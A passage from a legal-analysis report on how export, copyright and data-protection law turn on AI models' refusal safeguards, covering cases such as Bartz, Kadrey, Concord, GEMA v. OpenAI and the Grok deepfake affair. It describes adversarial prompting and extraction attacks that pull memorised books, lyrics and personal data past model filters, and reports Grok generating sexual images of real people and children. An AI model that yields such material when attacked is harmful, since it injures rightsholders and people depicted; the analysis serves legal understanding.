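Rozenshtein nevertheless called the government's authority "plausible". He expected Commerce to be concerned with dangerous answers, and his reasoning is the best available explanation of how export law connects to refusal safeguards. An answer that helps someone use hacking tools may be controlled technology, and giving it to a foreigner may require a licence. Foreigners can use the model without receiving anything controlled if Anthropic's filters stop such answers for everyone. If the filters fail,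 any foreign account might receive controlled technology, and cutting off all foreign access starts to look like a reasonable precaution.

On this view, the legal dispute becomes a factual one about how well the safeguards work, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about. But the published letter fits this argument poorly, because Lutnick required a licence for the models and did not mention individual answers. The Harvard essay adds that answers nobody has yet requested are at most "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release. The military-intelligence rule lets Commerce act on a risk only if it arises from an export, and weak safeguards do not amount to an export, even though they make precaution more sensible.

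Mayer Brown allows for a narrower reading, in which BIS is trying to address these models' offensive outputs and is not claiming power over AI models generally. Lutnick's decisions to relax the order once he was satisfied with the safeguards are consistent with both this reading and the broader one. Even if Commerce claims power over all access, it can still lift a restriction when better safeguards reduce the risk.

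Even if everyone accepted Rozenshtein's argument, they would still have to agree on which failures matter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two approaches: a government could restrict a model only if it gives adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere, or restrict any model with a sensitive capability.

Under the incremental approach, Anthropic's finding that other public models could do everything in Amazon's report is a strong defence, because the leak added little. The Biden rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open ones followed similar logic. Under the capability approach, comparison with other models is irrelevant. Hoefer thinks agencies will gradually adopt the capability approach because it is easier to administer, and takes seriously the argument that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.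 The capability approach would also make small safeguard failures much more damaging to the developer.

### The Legion lawsuit

One lawsuit gave a court the chance to settle some of this. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's development team included Canadians working in Canada, who lost access to the models they used. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

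Legion LegalTech claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency-powers statute behind US sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also disputed that cloud access is a release and argued that the model and its outputs were protected informational materials.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The account mentions no ruling, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* leaves no precedent.

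Legion might have struggled even with good arguments. In an earlier ECRA appeal, which Judge Katsas decided, the plaintiffs challenged export restrictions on foreign entities that violate human rights and framed their claim as a breach of "clear and mandatory" legal limits. If a court held the next challenger to that standard, showing that Commerce had read an unclear rule too broadly might not be enough.

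### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving Commerce a power that the department seemed in June to assume it already had. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including the internet, if the department finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

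In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current law does "not explicitly cover" it. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is useful evidence but not conclusive, since members of one chamber in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

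The bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, though one also mentioned remote access to tools for offensive hacking. The House text might cover a chatbot if the model is a controlled item, which would leave that dispute unchanged. The Senate version, S. 3519, is less likely to cover one. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure services as too narrow.

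The bill was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the office of Sen. Banks, named three AI chip bills expected to join the Senate's annual defence bill, but not this one.

### Guidance from the agencies

When the Law Reform Institute published its tests, neither the State Department nor Commerce had issued authoritative guidance on how export rules apply to a model's answers. Commerce does not appear to have issued any since. A BIS policy statement on AI covers the chips that companies use to train models, not the answers those models give.

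Commerce could clarify its position without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could place models with those features in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence. They would still need to know whether a refusal safeguard can remove the licence requirement and, if so, how well the safeguard has to work.

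## When does copyright law depend on a model not reproducing works?

A company that trains a model on copyrighted works may copy them when it assembles the training data, when the model's parameters retain them, and when the model repeats them to a user. A filter on the model's answers can prevent only the last of these. American judges have still counted such filters in favour of the training itself, because it matters under US law how much of a work reaches the public and whether that material replaces the original. Under a German court's stricter view, a model that retains a work can infringe copyright however well its answers are filtered.

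### How a model comes to hold a work

A model has memorised training text, images or music when it has retained them closely enough to reproduce them. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous number of texts. If a passage appears on many websites, as the lyrics of a popular song may, the model trains on it repeatedly and may end up predicting it word for word. Training spreads whatever the model retains across its parameters, so there is no separate file of the lyrics that an engineer could open or delete.

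Developers can discourage recitation by training the model further or by putting a filter between the model and the user. Neither necessarily removes the memorised work from the parameters, so it matters whether a court treats those parameters as a copy.

### The filter in Bartz v. Anthropic

US judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors over the training of Claude, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the absence of infringing answers when weighing three of these factors.

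Judge Alsup discussed the filter under the first fair use factor. Under the third, Anthropic's copying of entire books was a problem, but Alsup held that the test is how much of a book becomes accessible to the public as a competing substitute, and nobody had alleged that Claude's answers contained any of the authors' text. Under the fourth, he found that the training copies did not displace sales, again because no copies or close imitations had reached readers.

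The plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing text reached users, so Alsup did not have to decide how well the filter worked. His ruling sets no acceptable failure rate and describes no test that a filter must pass. The law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic* notes that the model may produce infringing text that the filter then blocks, and that the plaintiffs did not challenge this intermediate text. Neither side raised the possibility that the filtering software uses copies of the books.

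Alsup would probably still have found the training transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose, even if the model had reproduced the books for users. His finding did not depend on whether the model had memorised them. If training reasonably required copies inside the model, he wrote, those copies served the same transformative purpose. Regular reproduction would have weakened the fair use defence more under the third and fourth factors, where he relied on the fact that no copies reached the public.

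His ruling did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. Later in 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, so an appeals court is unlikely to review his reasoning about the filter in this case.

### Testing Llama in Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided a similar case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta over its Llama models. His ruling, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), rests on evidence about what the models would reproduce.

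Meta had trained Llama further to stop it memorising and repeating certain text, including copyrighted material. Experts for both sides then tried adversarial prompting, which is designed to make a model recite its training data. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 from the version most prone to recitation in 60% of her tests. She acknowledged that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

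An attack that works 60% of the time would be a serious problem for a company under an order forbidding any reproduction. Judge Chhabria focused more on the length of the passages than on how often the attack worked. Fifty words are 0.05% of a 100,000-word novel, and an earlier court had allowed Google's book search to show scattered snippets totaling as much as 16% of a book. Chhabria noted that a continuous passage of that length would raise a very different question, and that even a short extract can matter if it contains the heart of a work.

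The case also shows that a developer can win without a filter on its own servers. Meta lets people download Llama, and the measures that the experts tested were part of the model's training. Downloaded copies keep such measures, but someone who retrains a copy may weaken them.

Chhabria thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases, and that preventing recitation would not in general make it lawful. Authors can also argue that a model will flood the market with competing books that copy none of their sentences, an argument known as market dilution. He expected this argument to succeed often, but Meta won because the authors who sued it had offered no evidence of dilution. An output filter would not defeat the argument, because the competing books contain no copied text for it to block.

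Alsup had rejected the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates more competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt. His view fits the facts better, since one person with a model can produce far more books than a classroom of children. Other judges, however, are free to follow either ruling.

Chhabria added that a company that loses on fair use will often have to pay for a licence, and will have to stop only if it can't or won't. Under copyright law, then, weak safeguards may only make a model more expensive to offer, whereas the June export order took Fable 5 off the market at once.

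Authors who sue in the future may have stronger evidence that models reproduce their work than these two groups did. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues report recovering long passages of copyrighted books from deployed commercial models.

### The Copyright Office's view of guardrails

In the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (pre-publication version, May 2025), the US Copyright Office accepted that a model's parameters can themselves amount to copies of works the model has memorised. But it also thought that copying whole works should count less against a developer when effective limits keep the model from outputting protected material. Judges don't have to follow the Office, which advises Congress on copyright. But its approach gives developers a reason to measure how well their filters work, because a filter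 that users easily get past is hardly an effective limit.

### The agreement on song lyrics

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers complained about the model's answers, which the authors who sued in *Bartz* had not challenged. The publishers sued in October 2023, identified 500 songs in their complaint, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would protect them until the case was over. They wanted Anthropic to keep its guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to stop training new models on unauthorised copies of those lyrics.

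Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments in November 2024 and strongly recommended that the parties agree on guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024). They signed an agreement on 30 December, and Lee made it an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 2 January 2025.

Anthropic may not materially weaken its existing guardrails, and it must apply consistent guardrails to both user input and model output in new models and products.

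The publishers can report failures in writing for as long as the lawsuit continues. A notice can cover all or part of a song, or derivative works based on the lyrics. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously", and the publishers must cooperate in good faith with its investigation. The publishers can also ask the court to intervene quickly, and the court may enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means".

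The agreement sets a safeguard condition and a procedure for failures, but it includes no maximum failure rate, deadline in days or independent testing. It defines the guardrails as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent" infringing outputs, which describes their purpose but not their performance. It also includes no measurement of how well they worked when the parties signed, so if the publishers ever claim that a change has made the guardrails materially weaker, both sides will have to reconstruct that baseline.

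A single leaked lyric therefore does not automatically put Anthropic in breach. The publishers can report it, and Anthropic must then investigate. The procedure even allows Anthropic to respond that it will not fix the problem, though the publishers may then go back to the judge.

Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement left the dispute over training unresolved. In March 2025, Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reports that the publishers filed a new suit in January, accusing Anthropic of downloading pirated lyrics with the file-sharing system BitTorrent and naming two of the company's founders as defendants. A guardrail on Claude's answers would not help against that claim, because it concerns how Anthropic obtained the lyrics.

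### The model itself as a copy: GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the judges found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics, both within the models and in their answers.

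GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as for the words of a particular song, without letting it search the web. The answers reproduced the lyrics recognisably. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data, and the judges thought they were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked the answers. To show how a user can do this, it offered a riddle with thirteen tasks whose solutions together formed lines from two of the songs. But the judges contrasted the riddle's elaborate instructions with GEMA's plain questions and concluded that the model had supplied the lyrics itself.

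The judges then found that memorised lyrics are a copy in law, because EU law covers copying in any form and by any technical process. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy even though it discards much of the recording. It did not matter that nobody could identify where in the model a song was stored. The difficulty of retrieving the song did not matter either, since a copy can exist even if recovering it requires full access to the parameters.

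On that reasoning, OpenAI would have been liable even with a perfect output filter, because the model would still contain the lyrics. A filter could make the infringement harder to prove, though researchers can look for memorised text by measuring the probability a model assigns to it.

OpenAI relied on Germany's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the judges applied this exception to copies made while preparing the training data but not to training the model itself. Alsup had also assumed memorisation but still found for the developer. The outcomes differed mainly because fair use let him weigh the purpose and effects of the copying, whereas the Munich judges needed a specific exception that covered the copies in the model.

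The judges also held OpenAI directly responsible for the answers, because it had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and GEMA's simple prompts had not dictated the content. The judges left open whether responsibility could shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer.

For one of the rights at stake, making a work available to the public, the judges required only that users could retrieve the lyrics, even if nobody had. A filter should help a company, because lyrics that no user can obtain are hard to describe as available. But it would have to catch more than exact matches, because the judges found a genuine chorus recognisable in one answer even though ChatGPT had changed its punctuation and surrounded it with invented verses.

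LG München I ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages. The court refused it a transition period. Like the Amsterdam order against Grok, this order imposes a result condition, because it bans the lyrics from the answers and allows no failures. It goes further by also covering the models, where OpenAI can comply only by getting permission or no longer reproducing the lyrics in them. The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

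### GEMA v. Suno

The same court applied these prohibitions to music in LG München I (2026), its 31 July judgment against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs. The case concerned five songs and the chorus of a sixth, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The court forbade Suno to store the works in a model in Germany, to make them publicly available there through its service, and to reproduce altered versions in its output. It also forbade Suno to copy the works for training in the United States, an unusually broad territorial scope for a German court order.

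The prompts were less simple than those in the OpenAI case. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another. GEMA said they then chose the output that showed the infringement most clearly. One convincing output per song can therefore be enough evidence for a prohibition, even if the model also produced many less convincing ones.

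Suno said it had safeguards against infringement. GEMA replied that they were not yet in place when GEMA sued, and that they limited only what the model reproduced and did not remove the works it had memorised. The judges' separate ban on storing the works in the model is consistent with GEMA's second point, because Suno could improve its output filter and still violate that ban.

### Getty Images and the question for the EU court

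A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about a model's parameters in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store or reproduce them. She later allowed Getty, which licenses photographs, to appeal on this point.

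The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich judges had evidence that nine particular lyrics were retrievable from OpenAI's models, while Smith decided the case on the basis that Stable Diffusion had never stored Getty's works. An English court might treat a model differently if it were proven to have memorised a particular photograph. The courts still differ in emphasis, because the Munich judges were willing to accept that statistical relationships between words can contain a copy.

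Refusals affected the London case before the judgment. Getty had complained about images the model generated, but dropped that claim during the trial, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. This gave Getty the practical result it wanted for those images, without a ruling on whether the blocks were reliable enough. Getty also dropped its claim about training, for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

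In 2025, a Hungarian court referred similar questions to the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v. Google*, after a press publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced protected material from its website. The questions include whether training involves copying, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it, and whether the provider is responsible when a user's instruction leads the chatbot to repeat an article. German courts must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law, so its answers could support or contradict much of the Munich court's reasoning.

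### The EU code of practice

European companies and their foreign competitors also have a written standard for outputs in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise, in its copyright chapter, to use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or usage policies. For free and open-source models, they may instead warn users in the accompanying documents that such uses are prohibited. The commitment about outputs applies whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another business.

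This is a fairly loose effort condition because the chapter sets no numerical limit on failures. Companies that sign the chapter also commit to providing a contact point and a way for rightsholders to complain, much like the notice procedure in the lyrics agreement. Signing does not protect a company from an infringement suit. OpenAI could meet every filtering commitment and still lose under the Munich court's reasoning, which concerns what remains inside the model.

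### Image generators and Cox v. Sony

Film studios have cited the lack of refusals in lawsuits against AI companies. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery brought a similar suit in September. All three then sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo video generator. The studios say these services produce recognisable characters such as Darth Vader on request. In the first complaint, Disney and Universal argued that Midjourney already had the technical means to block violent or nude images and could have protected their characters in a similar way.

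A developer whose safeguards can already recognise nudity will struggle to claim that filtering images is impossible, though recognising every protected character is harder. A new picture of a character may infringe copyright without matching any image in the training data, so a filter that looks only for duplicates would miss it.

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court greatly narrowed one ground for holding a provider liable for its users' copyright infringement. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies had sued an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged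 infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

This ruling helps an AI company whose filter occasionally fails, because installing the filter is evidence that the company did not want users to obtain infringing copies. Inaction alone also no longer makes a company a contributor to its users' infringement, even after a publisher reports that its chatbot is reproducing lyrics.

But *Cox* leaves open who made the copy. An internet provider carries files that other people have chosen, whereas a generative model generates the answer itself. A copyright owner can therefore argue that the AI company infringed directly, as the Munich court held under German law. Leaks can also weaken a company's separate fair use defence of its training, even if the company never intended them.

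A company can also be vicariously liable if it profits from infringement that it could have stopped. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that in March the court in the lyrics case dismissed the publishers' claims about users' infringement, including the vicarious claim, because they had not shown that any third-party user had infringed. The court allowed them to try again, and in October it let the revised vicarious claim proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers had alleged that Anthropic earned money both when users requested lyrics and when Claude supplied them. The court found this allegation of profit plausible but did not decide whether it was true.

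*Cox* also does not release a company from promises it has made to a court. Under the lyrics agreement, Anthropic must still investigate and answer the publishers' notices, even if ignoring them would not make it liable for contributing to anyone's infringement.

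## When does data protection law depend on a model not revealing personal data?

A model can memorise people's phone numbers, illnesses or criminal records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If someone can extract this information from a model, the model may count as personal data. The company then needs a legal basis for running the model as well as for training it. A filter on the model's answers can help the company establish that legal basis, but it does not by itself take the model outside the GDPR.

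### The test for an anonymous model

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have an incentive to argue that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by Ireland's data protection authority, explains when that argument can succeed. The EDPB brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. These authorities are expected to take "utmost account" of the opinion but still decide each case themselves.

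Some models can never be anonymous because they are designed to provide personal data from their training. The Board's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate that person. Other models may still hold personal data "absorbed" in their parameters, even though nobody intended it. Inaccurate information that a model infers about someone can also count as personal data.

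For these other models, an authority considers two ways personal data might get out. Someone with access to the parameters might extract it directly, or a user might obtain it by asking questions, deliberately or by accident. The likelihood of each must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used in training.

The Board gives no percentage, but a low average leak rate would not be enough to make a model anonymous. Suppose a developer tests its model on 10,000 people and obtains the home address of only one. The average leak rate is 0.01%, but if the same question reveals that person's address every time, the likelihood of extracting that person's data is close to 100%, so the model is not anonymous.

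The authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model. Which means are likely depends on the training data and method, who can reach the model, what other information they have, how much time and money an attack takes, and how the technology is developing. A public chatbot therefore needs to withstand more than a model that only a company's employees can use, but the authority must also allow for outsiders who gain access without permission. The Board does not discuss jailbreaks by name, but a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a web forum looks like a means people are reasonably likely to use.

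Authorities may examine how the developer chose its sources, removed personal data and trained the model. The Board specifically mentions privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. It also expects authorities to look at the scope, frequency and quality of testing. Attacks worth testing include attempts to make the model repeat its training data, and membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in that data. Passing such tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested.

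Ideally, the company's documents should show which threats it considered, which measures it took at each stage, who tested the model, when and how, and what they found. They should also include any data protection impact assessment and any advice from the company's data protection officer. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

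Filters have a limited role in this test. The Board notes that measures affecting a model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain by questioning the model without making it harder to extract directly. Even a perfect filter therefore leaves direct extraction open to anyone who obtains the parameters, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

### Hamburg's view

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information had reached a very different conclusion. The Commissioner's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data, and that the GDPR therefore does not regulate merely keeping one on a server.

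Language models split text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, and training adjusts numbers that represent how tokens relate to each other. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns that "ller" is likely to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The commissioner argues that these word fragments and the statistical links between them do not point to a particular person, unlike the items that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers.

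The Munich court later rejected a similar argument about song lyrics, but that was a copyright case, and the GDPR has its own requirement that information "relate" to a person. Still, if a model reliably gives a private person's address when prompted with their name, the link between the two seems to be more than a pattern of language.

The commissioner also doubts that extraction attacks prove much. Under *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice, a means of identifying someone doesn't count if the law forbids it or if it takes disproportionate effort. Researchers have reported extracting training data for about $200. The commissioner replies that this covered only the cost of 25 million queries, not the expertise, the time or the comparison with nine terabytes of partial training data. Deliberately overcoming a model's technical protections may also be illegal in Germany. If so,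 a refusal safeguard makes an attack harder and may also mean that the attack no longer counts as a means of identifying someone.

The Board relies on *Breyer* too, but tells authorities to consider accidental leaks and unintended access to the model. Its approach fits the evidence better. Researchers may need the training data to prove that an answer was memorised, but someone who sees their own phone number in a chatbot's answer can recognise it without that data. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) agree with the Board on the main point, arguing that models trained on personal data also memorise it, so the GDPR can continue to apply after training ends. The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position in between in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identification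 and says that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use it depends on the application.

The disagreement matters a lot to companies that use another developer's model. Hamburg holds that a developer's unlawful training does not make it unlawful for another company to use the model, but the Board holds that if the model still contains personal data, that company should first make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that this assessment would take considerable effort.

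Hamburg's data protection commissioner still treats refusals as necessary. The GDPR applies to what users type and what the chatbot answers, and people can ask to access, correct or erase their personal data in either. The commissioner tells companies that run a model themselves to keep the developer's safeguards and add their own, such as filters to prevent the extraction of personal data.

### Filters and legitimate interests

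If a model is not anonymous, the company must have one of the GDPR's legal bases. Asking everyone who appears in a huge collection of web pages for consent is impractical, so AI developers often rely on "legitimate interests" instead.

This basis involves three steps. First, the company must have a lawful, clearly described and real interest, such as offering a conversational assistant. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same end. Third, the interests and rights of the people whose data the company uses must not override the company's interest. Output filters are relevant to this third step, called the balancing test.

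If the balancing test seems to go against the company, the EDPB allows it to add mitigating measures. For models already in use, its examples include easier ways for people to have their data removed from outputs, and filters that prevent the model from repeating or generating personal data. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as mitigation, so a filter may count for less if the company had to install it to meet another duty, such as data security.

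A filter can therefore support lawful use without making the model anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the remaining chance of extracting personal data by any reasonable route is insignificant. In the balancing test, the authority weighs the harm people are likely to suffer against the company's interest. A filter that stops most leaks reduces that harm even though the data are still in the parameters. This is an effort condition with no set failure rate, though frequent leaks would presumably make the filter count for less.

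Even a good filter may not be enough, because the authority also considers how sensitive the data are, how the developer collected them and whether people could reasonably expect this use. People keep their right to object. If the original training was unlawful, the authority can order the company to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

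When a company uses a model that another company developed, the Board tells authorities to consider filters that the company using the model cannot bypass or influence. A developer that keeps its model behind its own filters can therefore put its customers in a stronger legal position than one that leaves filtering to them.

### ChatGPT in Italy

The closest the GDPR has come to taking a major model off the market was in Italy in 2023. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) recounts that on 20 March a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then switched ChatGPT off in Italy.

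The Garante set conditions in April, and ChatGPT returned on the 28th. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training and rely on consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis, not on its contract with users. It also had to check users' ages. People, including those who had never used ChatGPT, had to be able to object to the use of their data and have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI said it could not correct such information and offered to erase it.

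None of these conditions limited how often ChatGPT could reveal personal data. The Garante was concerned about false answers, but it let the service return without requiring proof that those answers had stopped. Permission depended mainly on informing people, having a legal basis and letting people exercise their rights, and much less on refusals.

After a longer investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the authority found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with them. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

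OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case entirely on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged infringements. The Garante's findings therefore no longer have legal effect, but no court has held that OpenAI's training was lawful. Early commentary in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) goes too far in describing the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision.

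### False statements about real people

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and people can demand that a company correct or erase false information about them. This is difficult with language models, because a false statement may have no identifiable source in the training data and no single location in the model.

In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI said that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also block other information about the person.

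A second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, was much more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The answer mixed this invented crime with true details, including the number of his children and his home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI let it search the web for information about people. But noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and that hiding it from users was not the same as erasing it.

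Blocking is a reasonable emergency measure in a case like Holmen's, where the worst harm comes from other people reading the accusation. It works less well for a wrong date of birth, because the person asked for a correction and the block only stops the model from giving a date. A block on a name can also affect everyone else who shares it.

No European authority appears to have ruled that blocking an answer is enough when the data remain in the model. Italy's authority came close in 2023, when it accepted erasure in place of correction, but it did not say that suppressing an answer counts as erasure. Hamburg's authority takes the view that people's rights apply only to inputs and outputs, so suppression could satisfy a request for erasure. But the Board lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data among measures that go beyond what the law requires, which suggests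 that a company can't assume these techniques fulfil a person's right to erasure.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

EU legislators may soon settle part of this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data for AI. The member states at first opposed it in the Council of the EU, where a draft from April 2026 rejected the article, even though the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had supported it on the condition that it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

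The Council then changed its mind, and on 21 October it adopted a negotiating position that restores the provision as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies could rely on legitimate interests both to develop and to operate AI, and that the balancing test would remain because it is part of that legal basis. But according to noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), the text presumes that the company's interest prevails, and it adds no material safeguards because the duties it mentions already apply. If noyb is right, companies would have much less need for output filters to tip the balance in their favour. The text's reference to the existing legal basis supports KIberblick's reading, but a court may have to decide.

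The Council would also leave the definition of personal data unchanged, so whether a model is anonymous would still matter. Its text asks the Board to explain what anonymisation requires in practice.

The Council's position deals separately with sensitive data, such as information about health, which the GDPR forbids companies to process unless an exception applies. Opinion 28/2024 did not analyse the GDPR's rules on sensitive data. Under the Council's position, training material could contain such data only incidentally, and a company that finds them would have to delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company would have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

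This would add a safeguard condition to the GDPR itself, with refusal as the fallback when erasure fails. KIberblick describes a duty to prevent disclosure, which sounds like a result condition. A single leaked diagnosis might then put a company in breach, unless the final text requires only reasonable efforts or the courts accept them as enough.

None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although Germany's reported objections were more about matters such as cookies than AI training. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

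## When is an image generator banned for weak safeguards against sexual images of real people?

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned an image generator if its purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or if it predictably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the EU prohibits outright, such as social scoring. A parallel ban, with the same test for safeguards, covers child sexual abuse material.

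### The Grok affair

Apps that undress people in photographs had been spreading for years. But xAI's Grok brought the problem its widest public attention, according to Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Early in 2026, users of X had Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million such images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them showed children (cited in *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*).

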